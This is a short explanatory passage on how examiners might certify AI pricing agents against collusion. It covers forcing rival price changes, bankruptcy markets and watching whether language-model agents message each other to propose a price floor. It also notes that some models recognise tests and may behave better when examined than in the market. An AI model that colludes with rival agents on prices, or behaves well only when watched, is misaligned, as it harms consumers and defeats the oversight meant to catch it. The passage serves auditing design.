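To test a pricing agent, an examiner could force a rival to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, and also force it to raise its price, to see whether the agent is punishing the cut or would react to any unusual price. The examiner would need to test the agent against unfamiliar opponents as well as copies of itself. The examiner could also run a second market in which rivals can go bankrupt, to see whether the agent charges less when it could drive one out. For language-model agents, the examiner would also have to let them message each other and see whether they propose a price floor.

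A certificate would be hard to keep valid, because a change of prompt can change an agent's prices and a provider can update the underlying model overnight. Some language models recognise tests, so they might behave better in an examination than in the market. Passing would also cost a small shop relatively more than a large one, which could reduce the competition the scheme was meant to protect. Limiting the requirement to large firms and to vendors that serve many competitors would spare small shops most of that cost. Regular tests on records of the agent's real decisions would make it harder for an agent to behave well only when examined.
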